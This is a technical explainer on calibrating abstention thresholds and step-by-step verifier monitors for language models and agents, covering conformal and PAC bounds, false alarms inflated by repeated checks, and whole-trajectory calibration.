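Sampling eleven answers to each question takes a lot of compute. Tail-CRC, a method from November 2026, gives the same kind of guarantee with a single generation. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested it on two Qwen models solving math problems within a hard limit of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. If the model is still thinking when its allowance runs out, the system inserts a marker that ends the thinking and leaves room for an answer.

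Chen and Li first trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers given within the limit. They then froze each model and scored its answers by token surprise, the negative log-probability of each token. An answer's score is the average surprise of the most surprising 10% of the tokens written after the thinking ends. A high score means the answer is doubtful, so the system submits only answers that score below a cutoff.

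To set the cutoff, the developer runs the model once on each of n calibration problems and takes the j-th lowest score among the wrong answers, where j is (n + 1)α rounded down. If the model gave fewer than j wrong answers, the system submits every valid answer. If j is zero, it submits nothing.

For n = 300 and α = 6.5%, j is 19. The system submits only answers that score strictly below the 19th-lowest score among the wrong calibration answers, so at most 18 of those wrong answers are submitted. The 300 includes problems that the model answered correctly or not at all, because the wrong-submission rate is a fraction of all prompts.

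The bound again comes from symmetry. For each of the 301 problems, including the new one, we can compute a cutoff from the other 300. At most 19 problems can have wrong answers that fall below their cutoffs. The new problem is equally likely to be any of the 301, so the chance that the system submits a wrong answer to it is at most 19/301, or 6.31%.

The table shows results with a 4,000-token limit, a 6.5% target, and calibration problems from the same collection as the test problems. DAPO is a set of math problems whose test answers are whole numbers, and Omni-MATH contains harder, olympiad-level problems. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

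| Problems | Model | Correct / wrong before filtering | Correct / wrong after filtering | Selective error after filtering |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DAPO | Qwen3.5-4B | 47.9% / 5.0% | 47.9% / 5.0% | 9% |
| DAPO | Qwen3-8B | 41.4% / 18.9% | 33.9% / 7.1% | 17% |
| Omni-MATH | Qwen3.5-4B | 25.3% / 9.8% | 17.8% / 3.7% | 17% |
| Omni-MATH | Qwen3-8B | 29.3% / 30.3% | 16.7% / 5.8% | 26% |

The smaller model gave so few wrong answers on DAPO that the rule withheld none of its answers. On Omni-MATH, the rule had to withhold more than two-fifths of the larger model's correct answers to reach the target.

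The choice of score affects how many correct answers the threshold keeps. For the 8B model on Omni-MATH, the tail score had an AUROC of 0.756, compared with 0.628 for a score based only on the tokens of the final boxed answer. Focusing on the most surprising tokens, as the tail score does, had no consistent advantage over averaging surprise across the whole answer, since each method ranked answers better in 18 of the 36 comparisons.

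Chen and Li also tried to reduce errors through training alone, by giving wrong answers a reward of −1. On DAPO with the 8B model, this version submitted fewer correct answers (29.4%) and more wrong ones (10.2%) than Tail-CRC. The penalty also made the model more likely to run out of tokens before answering, which happened on 58.2% of problems instead of 36.1%. But when both models had calibrated cutoffs, the penalized model was not always worse. On Omni-MATH at the 8,000-token limit, it kept 4 percentage points more correct answers.

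### Why some test results miss the target

On Omni-MATH, Chen and Li calibrated nine models at two token limits and two targets for the wrong-submission rate, 6.5% and 10%. The rate on the test problems met the target in 28 of these 36 settings. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and test problems, so the eight misses do not contradict it.

By chance, a calibration set can contain unusually few confident mistakes, which makes the cutoff too lenient. For a model with many wrong answers and 300 calibration problems, the true error rate ends up above a 6.5% target about 42% of the time. The observed rate also varies with the test set. If the true rate were 6.3%, the observed rate on 300 test problems would have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The 36 settings share the same problems, so one unusual split can cause several misses.

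To measure this variation, Chen and Li randomly divided their 600 Omni-MATH problems into calibration and test sets 2,000 times. At the 4,000-token limit, the 8B model's wrong-submission rate averaged 6.31%, almost exactly the bound, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Random splitting guarantees that the problems are exchangeable, so this result confirms that the procedure works as intended but doesn't show that future problems will resemble the calibration set.

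In an earlier preregistered test using the boxed-answer score on DAPO, the 8B model had wrong-submission rates of 7.5% against a 6.5% target and 11.5% against a 10% target. Such misses can easily occur together. When Chen and Li later split the same data 5,000 times, both rates exceeded their targets in 37% of the splits.

A developer who needs protection for one particular calibration set can use the binomial bound instead. With 300 problems, a 6.5% target and δ = 5%, it allows 12 wrong calibration answers to pass instead of 18, so the system also withholds more correct answers.

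### Why selective error is harder to certify

On Omni-MATH, the 8B model with Tail-CRC gave wrong answers to 5.8% of all problems, but 26% of the answers it submitted were wrong. A user who relies on the submitted answers faces the 26% error rate. To lower that rate, the system must find a group of answers more reliable than the rest.

Selective error can also rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. If the best-scoring answer is wrong and the next two are right, submitting all three gives a selective error of 33%, while submitting only the first gives 100%. Conformal risk control does not cover such cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses that rise and fall as the threshold changes, the method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

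They propose replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. The new loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, which restores the guarantee, but this repair is useless for controlling selective error. To keep selective error at or below r, a developer can assign a loss of 1 − r to each submitted wrong answer, −r to each submitted correct answer and 0 to each withheld answer, and require an average of at most zero. Under the repair, a submitted correct answer has a loss of 0 instead of −r, because a more cautious threshold would withhold it. The system then submits nothing, because no negative losses remain to offset the wrong answers or the imaginary worst case.

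A less drastic version applies the repair to the average loss instead of to each case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this always gives an equal or lower estimate of the risk. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove its guarantee only in the limit of very large calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. First, a loss that never rises with caution makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning roughly that leaving a case out of the calibration data does not increase the loss on that case. Second, stability gives the error bound. Only the first step requires that the loss never rise with caution, so a method that achieves stability another way could still have a guarantee.

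Learn then Test handles selective error directly. Chen and Li fix ten cutoffs in advance and count the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them at each cutoff. With δ = 10%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 1% for each cutoff. If the target selective error is 10% and none of the N accepted answers is wrong, the p-value is 0.9ᴺ, which first falls below 1% at N = 44. If one answer is wrong, N must be at least 64.

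The minimum sample size counts accepted answers, not calibration problems. With the Tail-CRC cutoff, the 8B model would produce about 68 accepted answers on 300 Omni-MATH problems, and about 17 of them would be wrong. A much stricter cutoff might remove most of the errors, but it would also leave fewer answers to test. Weaker targets require fewer answers, with a minimum of 29 error-free answers for a 15% target, 21 for 20% and 13 for 30%.

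Chen and Li tried to certify nine models at two token limits and four selective-error targets, for 72 attempts on each problem set. On DAPO, 49 attempts succeeded, including all 18 at the 30% target but only 4 of 18 at 10%. In all 49, selective error on the test problems was below the target. However, the guarantee requires cutoffs chosen independently of the calibration data, and because the DAPO analysis was retrospective, Chen and Li could not establish that theirs were. On Omni-MATH, where they had registered the cutoffs beforehand, only 3 of 72 attempts succeeded, all at the 30% target.

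## What goes wrong when the score is checked at every step

Suppose a developer sets a threshold for each step so that 5% of correct calibration trajectories score below it at that step. Each threshold is right for its own step, but the system rejects a trajectory the first time its score falls too low. The overall false alarm rate is therefore the probability that a correct trajectory falls below the threshold at one or more steps, which can be far higher than 5%.

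### How the error grows with the number of checks

Let Aₜ be the event that a correct trajectory's score crosses at step t, and let each of these events have probability α. The union bound says that the probability of at least one crossing in T steps is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

Pr(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_T) ≤ Pr(A₁) + Pr(A₂) + … + Pr(A_T) = Tα

At 20 steps and α = 5%, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The false alarm rate would actually reach 100% if each step caught a different 5% of the correct trajectories. If every step caught the same 5%, the rate would stay at 5%. If the steps were independent, a correct trajectory would survive each one with probability 0.95, and the false alarm rate would be

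1 − (1 − α)^T = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Successive scores are rarely independent, because the verifier reads almost the same text each time. A simple model shows how much this helps. At each step after the first, let the score stay on the same side of the threshold as before with probability ρ, and otherwise draw a fresh score. Each step still has a 5% chance of a false crossing, but the chance of at least one crossing in T steps is now

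1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.05(1 − ρ))^(T−1)

Over 20 steps, this gives a false alarm rate of 41% for ρ = 0.5 and 14% for ρ = 0.9. Correlation slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and with ρ = 0.9 the rate reaches 42% by step 100.

Longer correct trajectories are therefore more likely to be rejected. This may partly explain why Liang and colleagues' coding-agent monitor rejected many more successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, where those runs were longer.

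*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had language models check reasoning traces for errors one step at a time, and flagged a trace if the model objected to any step. Claude Fable 5 left 96.7% of the sound traces unflagged, but DeepSeek V4 Flash left only 17.8%. If traces had ten steps and mistakes were independent, these figures would mean false objections at 0.3% and 16% of steps. On average, the models missed 42.2% of errors when checking step by step, against 38.3% when they saw the whole trace at once. The step-by-step checks were made without seeing later steps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of repeated checking.

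The Bonferroni correction is a crude fix that allows a false alarm rate of only α/T at each of T steps, or 0.25% per step for 20 steps and a 5% target. At that level, a conformal threshold needs 399 correct calibration trajectories before it can reject anything, compared with 19 for a single check. For PAC thresholds, with δ = 5% also split across the steps, the minimum rises from 59 to 2,394. The developer must also fix the maximum number of steps in advance. Setting one threshold on the lowest score of each whole trajectory avoids both problems.

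### Repeated significance tests

Statisticians knew of this problem long before language models existed. A significance test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time if the researcher runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Researchers often break these conditions by testing the data as they arrive and stopping at the first significant result. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice to 1940, when William Feller noticed it in studies of extrasensory perception. They also cite a well-known study of "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion. The team had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked for an effect along the way.

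In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated testing raises the false-alarm rate. In their best-known case, a researcher collects normally distributed data in equal batches and, after each batch, uses all the data so far to test whether the mean is zero. The true mean is zero, so every significant result is a false alarm. The middle column below gives their figures, as reproduced by Sanborn and Hills in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*. The last column gives the rates calculated with the formula for independent tests.

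| Number of tests | False alarm rate, accumulating data | False alarm rate, independent tests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate rises more slowly with accumulating data than with independent tests, because successive tests share most of their data. For example, the 19th and 20th test statistics have a correlation of 0.97. A false alarm is still certain if testing continues without limit, because the test statistic keeps fluctuating and eventually passes any fixed threshold.

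If the data's distribution is known, a stricter threshold can restore the 5% rate. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page note in which McPherson gave clinicians such thresholds. For ten tests, each must use a level of 1.07%. The Bonferroni correction would require 0.5% because it does not account for the correlation between tests.

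A developer cannot simply reuse these thresholds for a verifier, because the amount by which repeated testing inflates the false alarm rate depends on the kind of data. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, gives Armitage's figures for data in which each observation is a preference for one of two treatments. Testing after each of 20 observations produces a false alarm rate of 10.7%, compared with 24.8% for normally distributed data. A verifier's scores follow no standard distribution, and their correlation differs between agents and tasks.

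The problem returned on a much larger scale with online experiments. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compares the results, often on a dashboard that updates continuously. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows the dashboard of a test in which the two versions were identical. The "chance to beat baseline" still rose above the 95% significance threshold at some point, so a user watching the dashboard would have declared a winner.

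They estimate that such peeking can more than double the false alarm rate with 10,000 samples. An account of the later conference paper, *Peeking at A/B tests* (2017), gives a five- to tenfold increase for the same sample size. The higher estimate is more consistent with the 1969 figures, where 50 looks already raise the rate more than sixfold.

### A calibrated score that rejects most correct trajectories

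Perfect calibration at every step does not prevent this inflation. Suppose an agent produces 20-step trajectories, half of which are correct. At each step, the verifier gives a score of either 0.1 or 0.633. The probability of the low score is 0.05 if the trajectory is correct and 0.45 if it is wrong. Given whether the trajectory is correct, the scores at different steps are independent.

The score's expected calibration error is zero at every step. Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories, 500 correct and 500 wrong. At any given step, 25 correct and 225 wrong trajectories score 0.1, so 10% of the trajectories with that score are correct. The other 475 correct and 275 wrong trajectories score 0.633, and 63.3% of them (475/750) are correct.

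The system rejects a trajectory as soon as it scores 0.1. A correct trajectory survives all 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the false alarm rate is 64%. A wrong trajectory survives with probability 0.55²⁰, or less than one in 100,000. The system therefore rejects about 321 correct trajectories and practically all 500 wrong ones. Of the 821 rejected trajectories, 39% are correct, although the system rejected each one at a score of 0.1.

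| Steps checked | False alarm rate | Power | Share of rejected trajectories that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 95% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.7% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% | 39% |

The calibration at step 10 holds across all 1,000 trajectories, including those that scored low earlier. In use, the system has already rejected those, leaving about 315 correct trajectories and only 2 wrong ones when step 10 begins. At that step, about 16 of the correct ones and 1 of the wrong ones score 0.1, so about 94% of the trajectories rejected there are correct. By step 20, the figure is 99.97%.

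The agent's success rate falls from 50% to 18%, but a developer who monitored only submitted answers would think the filter was excellent. The system submits 179 answers, and essentially all of them are correct, so the selective error is close to zero.

### Calibration given the whole history

The score in this example is calibrated in the usual sense, given only its current value. Repeated checking requires a stronger condition, which is that the score is calibrated given all the scores so far:

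Pr(Y = 1 | S₁, S₂, …, Sₜ) = Sₜ

Under ordinary calibration, 10% of all trajectories that score 0.1 at step 10 succeed. Under the stronger condition, 10% succeed even among those whose first nine scores were high.

In the example, we can calculate a score that meets the stronger condition. The odds of success start at 1 to 1. A low score is nine times as likely from a wrong trajectory as from a correct one, so it divides the odds by 9. A high score multiplies them by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73. After nine high scores and then a low one, the odds of success are about 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. This matches the count at step 10.

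The system can instead reject a trajectory when this whole-history probability is at most 0.1. It then rejects if there is a low score at step 1, two by step 6, three by step 11, four by step 16, or five by step 20. Combining the same raw verifier scores in this way reduces the false alarm rate over 20 steps from 64% to 7.9%, and power is still 99.1%.

Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, prove the corresponding result for experiments. If a researcher computes the probability of a hypothesis from all the data so far, with correct prior odds, that probability stays valid no matter when the researcher stops. The decision to stop may depend on past and present data but not on future data. The result fails if the researcher uses only a selected part of the data, and a verifier score that reflects only the latest step has the same problem.

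This result concerns the share of rejections that are mistaken. To bound the false alarm rate, we also need the base rate p.

### A bound that does not depend on the number of steps

Suppose the score Sₜ is calibrated given the whole history, so that it equals the probability of success given everything up to step t. Let S₀ = p be the probability of success before the first step. The scores then form a martingale, which means that the expected next score, given the history so far, equals the current score. This holds because the current probability already averages over what the next step might reveal.

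The system stops at a step τ, which is the first step where the score is at most a, or the last step if that never happens. Whether τ has arrived depends only on the scores so far. The optional stopping theorem says that for a martingale confined between 0 and 1, such a rule cannot change the average:

E[S_τ] = p

Let r be the probability that the system rejects a trajectory. Every rejected trajectory has a score of at most a when the system stops it. The score is calibrated given the history, and the history alone determines whether the system stops, so at most a fraction a of the rejected trajectories are correct. The false alarm rate is therefore at most a × r / p, as with a single check.

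The theorem also limits r. The score at stopping is at most a for rejected trajectories and at most 1 for the rest, so

p = E[S_τ] ≤ a × r + 1 × (1 − r)

Rearranging gives r ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − a), and so

false alarm rate ≤ a(1 − p) / [p(1 − a)]

In the example, a = 0.1 and p = 0.5, so the bound is 1/9, or 11%. The actual rate of 7.9% is lower partly because the score often jumps past 0.1 to a smaller value.

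The formula does not include the number of steps, so the bound is the same for 20 steps as for 20,000. It also equals the bound for checking an ordinarily calibrated score once. The repaired thresholds given earlier for different base rates therefore remain valid under repeated checking if the score meets the stronger condition.

With the original step-by-step score, both parts of the proof fail. The average score at stopping is 0.20 instead of 0.5, and 39% of the rejected trajectories are correct instead of at most 10%.

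D. Kerridge published the bound in 1963 for hypotheses that are equally likely at the start, and Fowlie's *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (2021) gives a short proof for unequal starting odds. Repeated significance tests are certain to produce a false alarm eventually, and the bound rules out that kind of certainty. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, a researcher who keeps collecting data until the data give the true one a probability of just 1% will succeed only about 1% of the time, however long the experiment runs.

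### Why real verifiers rarely meet the condition

A verifier usually reads the whole unfinished trajectory, but its score can still be miscalibrated given its earlier scores. An exact probability of success given the text would not have this problem, because the text determines all the earlier scores. Real verifiers only approximate that probability, and ordinary calibration tests do not show whether their errors depend on the earlier scores.

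Expected calibration error groups trajectories by their current score. A group can have the right average even if the score is too low for trajectories that were doing well and too high for those that were doing badly. Isotonic regression has the same limitation, since it maps each current score to one new value. In the 20-step example, it would leave the scores unchanged because they are already calibrated at each step.

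Park and colleagues used a more demanding test, comparing the score with the results of sampled continuations. Qiao and colleagues did the same on four image-and-text benchmarks, and their reward model, BayesianPRM, had lower errors than three alternatives on each. If the error were zero for every partial solution, the score would meet the whole-history condition, but a low average error still allows large errors in the few trajectories that the system is about to reject.

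*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes process reward models, a type of verifier, as classifiers trained to estimate whether a partial solution already contains a logical error. Once a solution contains an error, every extension of it does too, so the probability that it is error-free stays the same or falls on average as the solution grows, whereas a martingale stays the same on average.

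Even a perfect error detector would not give the probability of success. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and any error ruins the final answer. After a sound first step, the detector would give a score of 1, but the chance of success would be 0.97¹⁹, or about 56%. If the model sometimes corrects its own mistakes, the score can also be too low, because a partial solution with an error may still lead to the right answer.

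Developers can look for violations of the whole-history condition without labels by testing whether changes in the score are predictable. In the 20-step example, the average score immediately after a 0.1 is 0.41, whereas a score that met the condition would stay at 0.1 on average. A score must pass this test to meet the condition, but passing isn't enough, since a constant score of 0.9 passes even if most trajectories fail.

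He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied a test of this kind to language models' reasoning. They had a judging model read the beginning and end of each piece of reasoning and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported a given conclusion. They then fitted a line that predicts the change in belief from the initial belief:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief

For a martingale, the slope β₁ is zero. He and colleagues found that initial beliefs predicted later changes across many models and prompts, on tasks including forecasting events and predicting which papers a conference would accept. The slope was typically positive, so models tended to move further in the direction they already favoured. For example, with a slope of 0.1 and β₀ = −0.05, an initial belief of 0.3 would fall to 0.28 on average, and a belief of 0.7 would rise to 0.72.

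These ratings measure the confidence a model expresses in a conclusion, not a verifier's estimate that a trajectory will succeed. But if a verifier relies on the model's expressed confidence, its scores could drift in the same way. Correct trajectories that began with low confidence would then tend to fall towards the rejection threshold without any new evidence against them.

A developer could try to build a whole-history score by multiplying the odds from each step, as in the worked example. That calculation is correct only if the steps are independent given whether the trajectory is correct. Sanborn and Hills show that the guarantee can fail when the data come from a mixture of sources that the assumed model does not describe. In one of their examples, a researcher compares the hypotheses that a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time, when the coin is actually fair. The evidence then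 shifts back and forth between the two hypotheses, and a researcher who keeps flipping long enough can obtain strong support for either.

Correct trajectories can be a mixture too. In a variant of the 20-step example, 80% of correct trajectories never receive a low score, while the other 20%, perhaps on unusual problems, receive one at a quarter of their steps. The chance of a low score at each step is still 5% for correct trajectories overall, so the score remains calibrated at every step. But multiplying the odds as if the steps were independent now gives a false alarm rate of about 15%, above the supposed limit of 11%. All the false alarms fall on this 20% of correct trajectories, and the system rejects 76% of them.

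Sadhuka and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by training a separate classifier for each step to estimate the chance of success from all the scores so far. They set the rejection threshold on held-out trajectories instead of using the formula, because these estimates can also be wrong.

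## Setting the threshold on the whole trajectory

To bound the chance of ever rejecting a correct trajectory, a developer can calibrate on whole trajectories instead of single steps. The developer scores each step of every correct calibration trajectory, keeps the lowest score from each trajectory, and sets the threshold from those minima using the one-decision rule. With 300 correct trajectories and a 5% target, the conformal threshold is the 15th-lowest minimum and the PAC threshold is the 9th-lowest. The system then uses the chosen threshold at every step.

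### Why the bound holds

Let c be the j-th lowest of the n calibration minima, and let m be the lowest score that a new correct trajectory would receive if it ran to the end. The system rejects the trajectory at the first step where the score Sₜ is below c. Such a step exists exactly when m is below c, so

Pr(Sₜ < c at some step t) = Pr(m < c) ≤ j/(n + 1) ≤ α

The first inequality follows from the rank argument for a single decision, applied to the minimum of each trajectory. If the n + 1 trajectories are exchangeable, their minima are too, because each is calculated in the same way.

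The proof holds no matter how the scores within a trajectory depend on each other. The scores can be strongly correlated or drift over time, and trajectories can differ in length.

However, the bound is an average over short and long trajectories, and long ones have more chances to dip below the threshold. Suppose half of the correct trajectories have 5 steps, half have 50, and the scores are independent. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate overall would reject about 0.9% of the short ones and 9.1% of the long ones.

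### The PAC version

Sadhuka and colleagues' algorithm uses a running quantity Mₜ that is high when a trajectory looks bad. Mₜ can be 1 − Sₜ or any other function of the scores so far, as long as the developer chooses it without using the threshold calibration data. The algorithm records the highest Mₜ in each correct trajectory, sorts these maxima and uses the binomial calculation to pick one as the threshold. As with a single check, it returns an infinite threshold if there are too few correct trajectories.

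The PAC guarantee also limits the average false alarm rate over calibration sets to α + δ. At least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets give a rate of at most α. The rest could give a rate of up to 100%, but they add at most δ to the average.

To keep the average below a target, Sadhuka and colleagues assign 90% of the target to α and 10% to δ. For a 5% target, α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, which requires at least 116 correct trajectories. A conformal threshold gives the same bound on the average with 19. The α + δ bound is also loose. With 300 correct trajectories and α = δ = 5%, it is 10%, but by the rank argument the average is at most 3.0%.

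### The maxwise conformal rule

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the conformal version to questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Reasoning models often write that something is missing but keep reasoning. The researchers compared reasoning about complete and incomplete versions of school math problems and collected 102 phrases typical of reasoning about the incomplete ones, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information".

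Their score is the density of these phrases, which the system calculates every 250 tokens by dividing the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far. For each calibration trace, the "maxwise" rule keeps the highest density at any check. With 200 calibration traces and a 5% target, the threshold is the 10th-highest of these maxima, and the system stops any new trace whose density exceeds it. The bound on the false alarm rate is 10/201, or 4.98%.

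One phrase in the first 250 tokens gives a density of 0.004, the same as 20 phrases in the first 5,000 tokens, so early phrases have a large effect on the maximum. Traces that end before the first check can never trigger the rule, but they belong in the calibration set with a density of zero. Leaving them out would keep the rule safe but make it stricter than necessary.

The calibration traces come from answerable questions, whether or not the model answered them correctly, so the 5% bound applies to answerable questions as a group. If the model gets 80% of them right, the false alarm rate among correct trajectories could in principle be as high as 6.25%.

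*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of threshold for language-model agents. Its monitor is a small recurrent network that estimates the risk of failure after every step. The table shows results for the version that predicts eventual failure, with a 10% target.

| Benchmark | Correct calibration runs | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebArena | 136 | 9.1% | 65.7% |
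| τ²-Bench | 718 | 10.8% | 87.8% |
| SkillsBench | 301 | 10.1% | 69.6% |
| TerminalBench | 1,111 | 10.9% | 87.9% |

The small excesses over 10% are consistent with chance, because with this much data the measured rate would have a standard deviation of 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. But every test task also appeared in the training data, so these rates are for new attempts at familiar tasks.

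### Thresholds that change along the trajectory

A flat threshold suits a score that has a similar distribution at every step. Suppose correct trajectories score about 0.5 at step 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 0.9 at step 20, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A flat threshold low enough to tolerate the early scores might be 0.2, which would miss a trajectory that fell to 0.5 at step 20, even though that score is 20 standard deviations below the mean for correct trajectories at that step.

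*Foresight* (2026), a study of failure detection for robots, deals with this by standardizing the score at each step: it subtracts the average score of successful runs and divides by a measure of their spread. It then takes the most suspicious standardized value from each run and uses those values to set the threshold. If the threshold were 3 standard deviations in the example above, the system would reject scores below 0.2 at step 1 and below 0.84 at step 20. The whole-trajectory proof still applies because each run still supplies one number.

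The bound is exact only if the averages and spreads come from separate data. *Foresight* computes the averages from the same runs that set the threshold. This pulls the averages towards those runs but not towards a new one, so the ranks are no longer exactly uniform. The effect should be small when there are many runs.

Another problem is that runs differ in length, and few reach the later steps. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) extends each shorter run by repeating its final score. If the averages and spreads are already fixed, the repetition can only make a calibration run's most extreme score more suspicious, so it cannot invalidate the bound.

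A simpler option is to ignore the early scores. Xie and colleagues found that scores based on token probabilities were uninformative at the start of a trace, when confidence is low on every question. They used separate training data to choose a starting point, then calculated the calibration maxima using only the scores from that point on.

### Splitting the error rate across checks

The alternative to calibrating on extremes is to divide the allowed error rate among the checks. The Bonferroni correction gives each of T checks a level of α/T, and the union bound then limits the total error rate to α, however the checks depend on one another.

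*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on an image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it, here over 18 steps, and the result is sometimes a copy of a training image. After each step, the paper's monitor estimates whether the final image will be a copy.

The target false alarm rate was 5%, and the 383 calibration trajectories were barely more than the 359 that the Bonferroni correction needs for 18 checks. The Bonferroni thresholds had false alarm rates of 1.7% and 2.1% for two different signals. The thresholds on maxima had rates of 5.0% and 4.4%, close to the target, and raised alarms earlier on average. Power was above 99% for both methods, but the test was easy because the researchers had excluded the 17,015 of 25,000 images that were neither clear copies nor clearly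 new.

The Bonferroni correction leaves much of the allowed error rate unused when neighbouring scores are similar, because the same trajectories tend to cross the threshold at several steps. It also depends on the far tail of each step's scores. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) compares Bonferroni with whole-series calibration for forecasting and finds that whole-series calibration has a larger advantage in the case study with longer-tailed errors.

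The correction is still useful when nobody can compute the extremes. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) considers systems whose stages come from different vendors and report only whether they passed. Li recommends joint calibration whenever all the scores are available for the same cases.

The Šidák correction gives each check a slightly larger share:

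α′ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/T)

If each check rejects at most a fraction α′ of the correct trajectories that survived the earlier checks, at least (1 − α′)^T = 1 − α of all correct trajectories survive all T checks. Independent checks satisfy this condition, and Li notes that the correction also holds under certain kinds of positive dependence. For 20 checks and a 5% target, α′ is 0.256%, only slightly above Bonferroni's 0.25%. Under any dependence, the union bound limits the total fraction of correct trajectories rejected to 20 × 0.256%, or 5.12%, which is only slightly above the target.

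### The renewal rule

Xie and colleagues use the Šidák correction in a second stopping rule, which treats uncertainty phrases as a renewal process. In such a process, the gaps between events are independent and follow one distribution. From the calibration traces, the developer estimates the average gap μ and its standard deviation σ, both in tokens. If Nₜ is the number of phrases in the first t tokens, the rule calculates

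Zₜ = (Nₜ − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

The numerator is the number of phrases above what is typical for that length. For large t, Zₜ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the system stops when Zₜ exceeds the normal cutoff for level α′.

The normal approximation can be poor at early checks. Suppose phrases arrive completely at random, with an average gap of 200 tokens, and the correction allows for 20 checks. At 250 tokens, the expected number of phrases is 1.25, and the rule stops at 5 or more. The true probability of 5 or more is 0.9%, over three times the intended 0.256%.

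The correction also requires the maximum number of checks, which depends on the trace's length and so isn't known in advance. Xie and colleagues use the median length of the calibration traces, so about half of similar traces will be longer than the correction assumes. If the median is 5,000 tokens, the correction allows for 20 checks, but a 15,000-token trace is checked 60 times. Even if each check had exactly the intended level, 60 independent checks would give a false alarm rate of 14%.

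The researchers acknowledge that their checks are not independent and that they cannot know the maximum length precisely. They call the renewal rule a practical approximation with no exact guarantee, though its average false alarm rate stayed below 5% on all four of their math benchmarks.

A Bonferroni correction can handle unlimited length by giving the first check α/2, the second α/4, and so on, since these shares never add up to more than α. But the tenth check would then have a level of 0.005% and need over 20,000 correct calibration trajectories. The maxwise rule avoids this problem because the calibration maxima already reflect how long correct traces run.

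### What must match between calibration and use

A threshold on extreme scores is valid only if calibration and deployment produce those extremes in the same way. First, both must use the same score, so the developer must fix the verifier, its prompt and any rescaling before calibration. The developer also must not train the verifier on the calibration trajectories, because this could give them unusually good scores and make the threshold too strict.

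Calibration and deployment must also use the same language model, decoding settings and tools. Jing and colleagues could ensure this by drawing all their trajectories from one frozen model, with the same sampling method and independent random seeds. If a developer raises the sampling temperature after calibration, the new trajectories are no longer exchangeable with the calibration trajectories.

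Checking less often than during calibration is safe if every check falls on a calibrated position. For example, a developer who calibrated every 250 tokens can check every 500, because this only removes opportunities to reject. Checking every 50 tokens would add four new checks for each calibrated one, which the calibration minima do not include.

The maximum length affects which trajectories are correct. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens lets some longer trajectories succeed, and the calibration set contains no examples of them. Lowering the limit is easier to handle if the model writes the same text under either limit, because the developer can discard the calibration trajectories that would no longer finish and recalculate the threshold.

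Finally, every trajectory used for calibration must be allowed to finish, including those the current filter would reject. Suppose a filter already rejects 5% of correct trajectories, and the developer recalibrates at 5% using only the survivors. The new threshold rejects the old 5% plus 5% of the remainder, for a total of 9.75%. If the developer keeps recalibrating this way, the false alarm rate reaches 40% by the tenth threshold, although it appeared to be 5% at each calibration.

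### Valid thresholds that catch few failures

In the 20-step example, where each score is either 0.1 or 0.633, 64% of correct trajectories score 0.1 at least once. About 192 of 300 correct calibration trajectories would therefore have a minimum of 0.1, so the threshold, which is the 15th-lowest minimum, would also be 0.1. The system rejects only scores below the threshold, so it never rejects anything, and both the false alarm rate and power are zero.

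Breaking ties at random barely helps. The system could randomly choose 7.8% of trajectories in advance and reject those if they ever score 0.1. This would raise the false alarm rate to 5%, but power would be only 7.8%, compared with 5% from rejecting trajectories entirely at random.

Real scores can cause the same problem. Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with older anomaly detectors, two of which normally use a score with only a few distinct values. None of those values could trigger an alarm at the conformal threshold, so they had to use a finer score.

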